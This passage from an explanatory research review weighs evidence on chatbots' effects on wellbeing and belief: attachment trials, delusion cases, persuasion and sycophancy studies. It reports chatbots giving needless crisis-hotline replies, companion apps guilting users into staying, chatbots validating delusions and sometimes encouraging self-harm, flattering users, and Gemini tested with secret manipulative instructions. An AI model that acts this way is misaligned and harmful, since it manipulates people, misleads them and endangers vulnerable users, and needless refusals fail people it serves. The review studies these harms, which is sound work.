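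Critics reply that approval may itself be a symptom of dependence. The same paper cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which might make it hard for a company to retire even a dangerous product. The worry has some support from Anthropic's finding that users who had adopted false beliefs approved of their conversations more often than average.

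But if every protest counts as a symptom of dependence, nothing a contented user says can count in a chatbot's favour. Dependence differs from fondness because it involves loss of control and damage to the rest of the user's life, and a post demanding GPT-4o's return is evidence of neither. The protesters also chose to post, so they can't be taken to represent the much larger number of people who switched to GPT-5 without comment, or any who were relieved to be rid of the old model.

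Jacobson was surprised that people in the Therabot trial treated the software almost like a friend. His team counted that bond as a strength because patients who trust their therapist tend to do better. Critics might call the same bond a warning sign in a companion app. The difference may be the bond's purpose, since a therapist hopes the patient will eventually stop coming.

### Harm done by safeguards

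Safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay from its chatbots. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites research in which users experienced the change as equivalent to their companion's death, and other research that describes users as "distraught". The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

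Both sides can cite this case. Sceptics can argue that the company harmed its customers by taking away something they valued. Supporters of safeguards can answer that nobody should depend so heavily on a product that one company can alter overnight, and that users would have suffered the same loss if the company had gone bankrupt. These points are compatible, because the abrupt change harmed users whose attachment had made them vulnerable.

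Refusals and sudden changes of tone are a subtler problem. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a more cautious model partway through, and users complained that ChatGPT had turned cold just when they were confiding in it. Suppose a widow tells a chatbot about her day each evening, as she once told her husband. One night she writes that she doesn't know how to go on without him, and the chatbot replies with only a hotline number. The number might save her life if she is in danger, but if she is only grieving, she may feel rebuffed and say less the next time, even if she is in danger then.

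Such misfires do happen, as with the needless crisis resources in Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. How much they hurt people is much less clear, because the evidence is mostly complaints from users who chose to speak up. Sceptics find the same weakness in the anonymous stories of people harmed by chatbots. A sceptic who rejects those stories as grounds for a new risk category cannot consistently use the complaints as grounds for dropping safeguards.

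A company could avoid some of this harm without weakening its protections. In #keep4o posts, users discussed how much notice OpenAI gave, how fast it retired the model and whether the replacement was ready. Longer notice and a gradual handover would address these complaints. Similarly, a chatbot can ask the widow what she means before giving her a hotline number. But if the old model is itself dangerous, longer notice also keeps users exposed to it for longer.

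## Does chatbot use cause emotional dependence and psychological harm?

People who are lonely or becoming ill may use chatbots more than others, so heavy users could have worse mental health on average even if chatbots harmed nobody. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. Many of them may have been lonely before they installed the app. A divorce or a lost job could also lead to both loneliness and heavy chatbot use.

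Most of the evidence is nevertheless correlational. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel and colleagues' review of 119 papers, found that people who use chatbots compulsively or withdraw from others tend to have more symptoms of mental illness. Surveying the same people twice gives slightly better evidence of causation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But people whose friendships are already failing might both turn to an AI companion and become unhappier.

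### What a randomised trial can settle

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment probably caused the difference. This applies only to what the researchers assigned. If they assign people a warm or a cold chatbot but let them choose how long to talk, they can measure the effect of warmth but not of talking longer. A trial in which everyone uses a chatbot can't show whether using one is worse than using none.

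Trials mostly can't measure rare harms. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would develop psychosis in a given month, and that using a chatbot doubled the risk. In a one-month trial with 1,000 people in each group, the expected number of cases would be 0.1 without the chatbot and 0.2 with it, so there would usually be no cases in either group. Researchers also can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot to see whether they fall ill. The evidence on delusions and suicide therefore comes largely from medical records, case reports and transcripts, while the evidence on attachment comes largely from trials.

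### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, answer a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or discuss an impersonal topic (such as how history had shaped technology).

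Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people who used the engaging voice scored an estimated 0.11 points lower at the end than those who used text, and people who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. People assigned personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those assigned open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent.

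Even these estimates do not rest on randomisation alone, because the main analysis adjusted for how long each person talked. People assigned a voice chatbot talked for longer than those assigned text, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a comparison. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it most.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjustment for their starting levels of both. They were also more dependent and reported more compulsive use. Daily use was most strongly linked to dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how much time to spend, so these results are correlations.

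The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use and would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

In a companion study, Jason Phang and colleagues analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They used the same classifiers that Steven Adler later ran on the Allan Brooks transcripts. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Because people were using ChatGPT for their own reasons, the data are more realistic than data from a paid daily task. But the users weren't assigned to heavy use, so the study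 can't show whether it came before the dependence or followed from it.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, helped run two larger trials that varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly small model whose inner workings anyone can modify. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it to make five versions. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

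In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional subjects or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In a randomised comparison, warmer versions of a chatbot made people more attached than colder versions did. On 100-point scales, the warmer versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, the feeling of being understood by 10, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6. The effects were largest for a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off.

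Kirk and colleagues think that how much participants wanted the chatbots diverged from how much they liked them, as can happen in addiction. In the first session, participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting increased, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

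Overall, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

This pattern can fall well short of emotional dependence, since someone who grew a little bored with the chatbot but was sad to see it go could fit it. The researchers also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, and 44% did. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the trials. Taken together, the warmer versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

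The warmer versions had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Participants who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health and the emotional ones had no effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

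The two research teams seem to disagree about personal conversations, but they used different measures. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had personal conversations became slightly less dependent, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 9 points. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and people are more likely to do that after discussing their own problems than after debating government policy.

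These results also bear on whether the risk grows with capability. A small model was enough to produce attachment, and giving it a memory had little effect on most measures. However, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025 the typical new model was approaching the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment. Developers could reverse that trend without making their models less capable.

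### Giving up AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial from November 2026 that made the comparison the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. In it, 306 people stopped using AI while 319 served as a control group. Those who stopped became less lonely and had more social interaction, relative to the control group. The trial, which resembles Hunt Allcott's study of people who left Facebook, is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use displaces some human contact.

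However, participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. Many had used AI mainly for work or entertainment, so companionship may not explain the result. For example, someone who would normally ask a chatbot about a spreadsheet might have asked a colleague instead and enjoyed the conversation.

Other trials give less reason for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In the six-month Mexican trial of a purpose-built mental health app, women with access to it felt less isolated. How chatbots affect people's social lives probably depends on the product and what people use it for.

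### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps discourage users from ending conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. Apps can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

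De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for tactics such as guilt, neediness, hints that the user would miss something, and language about physically holding the user back. They found at least one in these shares of replies:

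| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---:|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is evidence that a companion app can do without these tactics. The audit doesn't establish that the other companies designed their apps to use them. On Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters, so a clingy reply could come from how a user wrote the role.

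De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who talked to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When Jessie said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also kept people in the chat longer, including a message that described Jessie grabbing the user's arm, after which people stayed for 63 seconds.

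The "one more thing" message kept people talking by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and three-quarters of those users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

This is good evidence that a chatbot can lead people to act against their stated intention. It's much weaker evidence of dependence, since the effect lasted less than two minutes in a single paid session. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose customers. The users who stay could be the ones most at risk, but the experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to find out.

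### Delusions in medical records

In October 2026 Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a study of patients with chatbot-related delusions and found that a high share were in their first episode of psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, and judged that chatbot use had contributed to psychosis in 28 of them.

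In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had amplified symptoms that the patient already had. In another 21%, it was the subject of the delusion. The chatbot appeared to have set off new symptoms in only three patients, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study. The researchers also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, so AI can become the theme of a delusion without any conversation with a chatbot.

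The records don't establish how much the chatbots contributed. Bergson and colleagues inferred their role from doctors' notes, using a clinically unvalidated rating system. The study probably missed some cases, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would not have recorded their use. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which the researchers connect with that model's sycophancy. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and OpenAI didn't release the notoriously flattering update until April 2025.

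A similar Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, covered about 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. PsyPost reports that a search of patients' notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read all 181 and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common possible harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

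Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, he now thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he accepts that causation needs more research. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but this could be because more patients were using chatbots or more doctors were asking about them. The Danish records are not strong enough evidence for the claim, made in a machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), that chatbot use "directly led" to worse illness and even suicides.

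### Case reports and transcripts

Case reports give more detail about individual patients, and the chatbot's role varies. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after he had started treatment for psychosis, so the chatbot can't have caused the original illness, though it may have made treatment harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose illness followed drug use. The patient's doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several influences and not the main cause.

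The case of a 13-year-old girl is harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, beginning three months before she went to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. This timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to her symptoms. But she also had cold symptoms, a mild fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia when she arrived, and doctors had to investigate physical causes.

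Some people seem to have fallen ill without any warning in their history. In 2025 psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described a woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. Brooks had no psychiatric history. But a person with no history of psychosis may still have been vulnerable, because everyone who develops it has a first episode.

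*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what chatbots write to people with delusions. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them, many of whom belonged to a support group. A language model labelled every message, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters in 78% of a test sample.

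Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic.

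Moore and colleagues included only logs with evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so their figures can't show how often chatbot conversations involve delusions. Most of the chats they could match to a model were with GPT-4o. In follow-up work, *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots conversation histories from 18 users who had shown evidence of delusions, and the chatbots still produced the kinds of reply associated with delusional spirals.

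### How a delusion might grow

Researchers have proposed a feedback loop to explain these conversations. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) compares it to folie à deux, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In an invented example, a man who has been sleeping badly might go through four steps:

1. **Belief.** He notices that his bus is often late on days when he has an important meeting, and asks a chatbot whether someone could be doing it on purpose.
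2. **Validation.** The chatbot tells him that he has a rare eye for patterns and is right to trust it.
3. **Elaboration.** He asks who might be responsible. The chatbot suggests a rival at work and a possible motive, and offers to help him keep a log. Its later replies build on the earlier ones, so the theory becomes more detailed and seems better supported.
4. **Isolation.** His wife tells him that buses are sometimes late. He finds her dismissive and stops discussing it with her, which leaves the chatbot as the only one he consults.

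He then returns to the chatbot with a firmer belief and more "evidence", and the process repeats. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that the chatbot could supply some of that evidence by inventing facts. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that in reported cases the conversations often begin with practical questions and become personal later, so the user may already trust the chatbot when the strange ideas appear.

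Transcripts provide good evidence of validation and elaboration, but the evidence for isolation is weaker. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes clinicians who see some users withdraw from other people and lose sleep over days or weeks, but both can also be early signs of psychosis. Nobody has directly shown that a chatbot's agreement made a patient's delusion stronger, because a transcript can't reveal how the same person would have responded to a chatbot that disagreed. *Technological folie à deux* and *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) both include simulations of the loop. These can show how a model answers a deluded user, but not how the answer affects a real one.

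### An illness already under way

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a symptom of psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares it to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Similarly, people entering a psychotic episode might talk to chatbots more, and talk about their delusions when they do.

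Delusions have also long involved the technology of their day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients used to believe they were receiving special messages from the radio and later from television. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, chatbots provide the content of a delusion but don't cause the underlying illness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) adds that nobody knows what condition most people in the reported cases have, so "psychosis" may be the wrong word for some of them.

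Unlike a television, however, a chatbot can answer a frightened person's questions and tell them that the messages are real. Sarma allows that a chatbot might bring an episode on sooner or make it worse, even if the person would have fallen ill anyway. That would still be a serious harm, because someone who might have recovered in a month could lose a job or a marriage. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether chatbots cause new illness. Both are compatible with chatbots aggravating an existing illness, which is what the Vanderbilt researchers thought had happened in most of their cases.

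Better studies could distinguish between these accounts. If chatbots cause new illness, first episodes of psychosis should become more common as more people use them heavily. Chatbots that question strange beliefs should also leave fewer vulnerable users with delusions than chatbots that agree with them. Sarma is collecting conversation logs from UCSF patients to compare with what doctors know about the patients' mental health. This could at least show whether changes in chatbot use come before or after the symptoms.

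He also describes a harm that doesn't involve delusions. A colleague's patient, who worries a lot about her health, asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring, but repeated reassurance can worsen this kind of anxiety.

### Suicide

One person in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The user had come to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and had declared love for the chatbot. The log shows severe delusions, but not whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Suicide rarely has one cause, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis.

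Across all the logs, the researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. In about 10%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Any such reply is a grave failure, though these 19 people were not typical users.

Fang and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower suicides overall, researchers would have to compare similar groups of people who use them to different degrees, and neither the transcripts nor the lawsuits provide that comparison.

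### How well the evidence supports each claim

Some claims in this debate have much better support than others. An unsupported claim may still be true, particularly if the harm is too rare for a trial to detect.

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer chatbots make people more attached within four weeks | Well supported | A large randomised trial found modest effects on several measures |
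| Emotional replies to a goodbye keep people talking | Well supported | A randomised experiment measured behaviour, though only for a few minutes |
| Chatbots sometimes validate and elaborate delusions | Well supported | Long transcripts document it |
| Everyday AI use makes people lonelier | Suggestive | People who gave up AI became less lonely, but they knew they had given it up |
| Heavy use causes emotional dependence | Suggestive | The two are correlated, but users choose their own hours |
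| Chatbots worsen psychosis in people who are already ill | Suggestive | Records, cases and transcripts agree, but none has a suitable comparison group |
| Warmer chatbots worsen the average user's mental health within a month | Unsupported | A large trial found almost exactly no effect |
| Chatbots cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability to it | Unsupported | Few cases fit, and doctors can't rule out a hidden vulnerability |
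| Chatbots increase the number of suicides | Unsupported | The evidence consists of individual cases, without a comparison between populations |

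## Do chatbots change what people believe and how well they think?

A chatbot can influence how people think even if they feel no attachment to it, by changing their opinions, making them overconfident or weakening their skills. A persuasive chatbot moves people towards the position it argues for, while a sycophantic one may make them surer of what they already believed. People can also lose skills when a chatbot gives them answers, even correct ones, that they would otherwise have worked out themselves.

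Persuasion and sycophancy are easier to study than delusions or suicide. Researchers can ethically try to change somebody's opinion of a tax, measure the result within minutes and explain the experiment afterwards. Losing a skill takes longer than changing an opinion, and there is less evidence on it.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each of 19 language models to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of the models, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

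A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control condition did. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

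Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them after the initial training mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also built a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by how much they are likely to shift a person's opinion. Choosing the top-scoring reply each time raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so effective propaganda doesn't require one of the most capable models. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point.

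The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the experiments, 81% of their factual claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or more facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones.

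These participants were paid, although they could have left after two exchanges and most stayed longer. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot. The experiments also measured stated opinions rather than votes.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Facts can persuade conspiracy believers, contrary to what many people had assumed, and a chatbot can address the specific evidence each person finds convincing.

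A rule against changing users' beliefs would forbid these conversations along with the harmful ones. Developers can't tell good influence from bad by how much a belief changes, so they need another way.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails, and a failed attempt still counts against the model.

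The team at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Depending on the experiment, participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read a set of cards that favoured one side, without using AI.
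- **Hidden goal.** They talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side but not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Instructed manipulation.** They talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of secret goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants stated their view again and made choices that they believed had real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

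Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their minds. For the first measure, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. These rates are approximate because its labels were 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones.

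Instructing Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but often made little difference to the outcome. The team's counts give these percentages:

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Instructed manipulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
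| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The figures for changing sides include only people who began on the opposite side. The figures for strengthened views include those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to complete agreement.

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it also made people more likely to invest real money. About 60% of those who talked to it staked some of their bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read cards. It had no significant effect on spending in the other two subjects, though people who talked to it about policy were more likely to sign a petition.

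On health, Gemini without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. But the health cards were unusually convincing, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users, and participants found Gemini repetitive on the subject. The result therefore doesn't establish that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

The tactics had mixed results. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when Gemini disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from a test in one country or on one subject may therefore not apply to another.

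Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) links the research to the harmful-manipulation level in the company's frontier framework and cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study also bears only indirectly on wellbeing risk. Its participants had no history with the chatbot and talked to it about funds and supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues leave mental health, companionship and romance to future research. Somebody who has confided in a chatbot for a year might be much easier to influence.

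### Flattery and quarrels

In the DeepMind experiments, Gemini had a goal of its own to promote. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side instead.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how readily 11 leading models take a user's side, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

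The team then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot agreed with them rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot for similar advice.

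Two more experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, found larger effects. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed people's judgement of the dispute, so a label reminding users that they are talking to AI would probably not help much.

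An important weakness of Cheng and colleagues' comparison is that it had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups may therefore have opened because agreement made people self-righteous, criticism made them humbler, or both.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and found a different kind of harm. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict, and those who used a sycophantic one did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one.

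Their longest trial, which lasted three weeks, assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use none. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became no surer of their views, and no less humble about them, than people who used the neutral one. But by the end they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The time they spent with other people did not fall relative to the neutral group, but they seem to have enjoyed it less.

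Ibrahim and colleagues think feeling understood without effort leads people to judge their friends by a higher standard. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The explanation is plausible, but the drop in satisfaction is small, and the team had planned to treat that measure as exploratory.

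### Flattery and decisions

Political opinions seem easier to strengthen. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed highly biased, so they may not notice when a chatbot is taking their side. The one-sided choice of facts drove the change in attitudes, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable, so a developer who removed only the validation could leave most of the problem in place.

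A chatbot can also mislead by supplying only examples that fit a user's theory. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Some received feedback that fitted their guess, others feedback that could disprove it. Economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

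The best evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots push people to extremes is an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, investing money and choosing how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without one.

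Talking to the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. One person might be inclined to give the stranger most of the money, for example, and another to keep it. If the chatbot had merely encouraged them both, their decisions would have moved further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

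The chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but the arguments against still gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. A version instructed to be more supportive brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

These results don't rule out harm in personal quarrels. When someone describes a fight with a sister, the chatbot has only that person's account, whereas on a tax question it can draw on facts that don't depend on the user. The participants also had no history with the chatbot and little at stake.

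The studies disagree about whether flattery makes people want to keep using a chatbot. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than a standard one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. But the standard one already flattered people about as much as the average model on the market. Users may like the present amount of flattery without wanting more, in which case commercial pressure would preserve sycophancy but not increase it indefinitely.

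### Learning and losing skills

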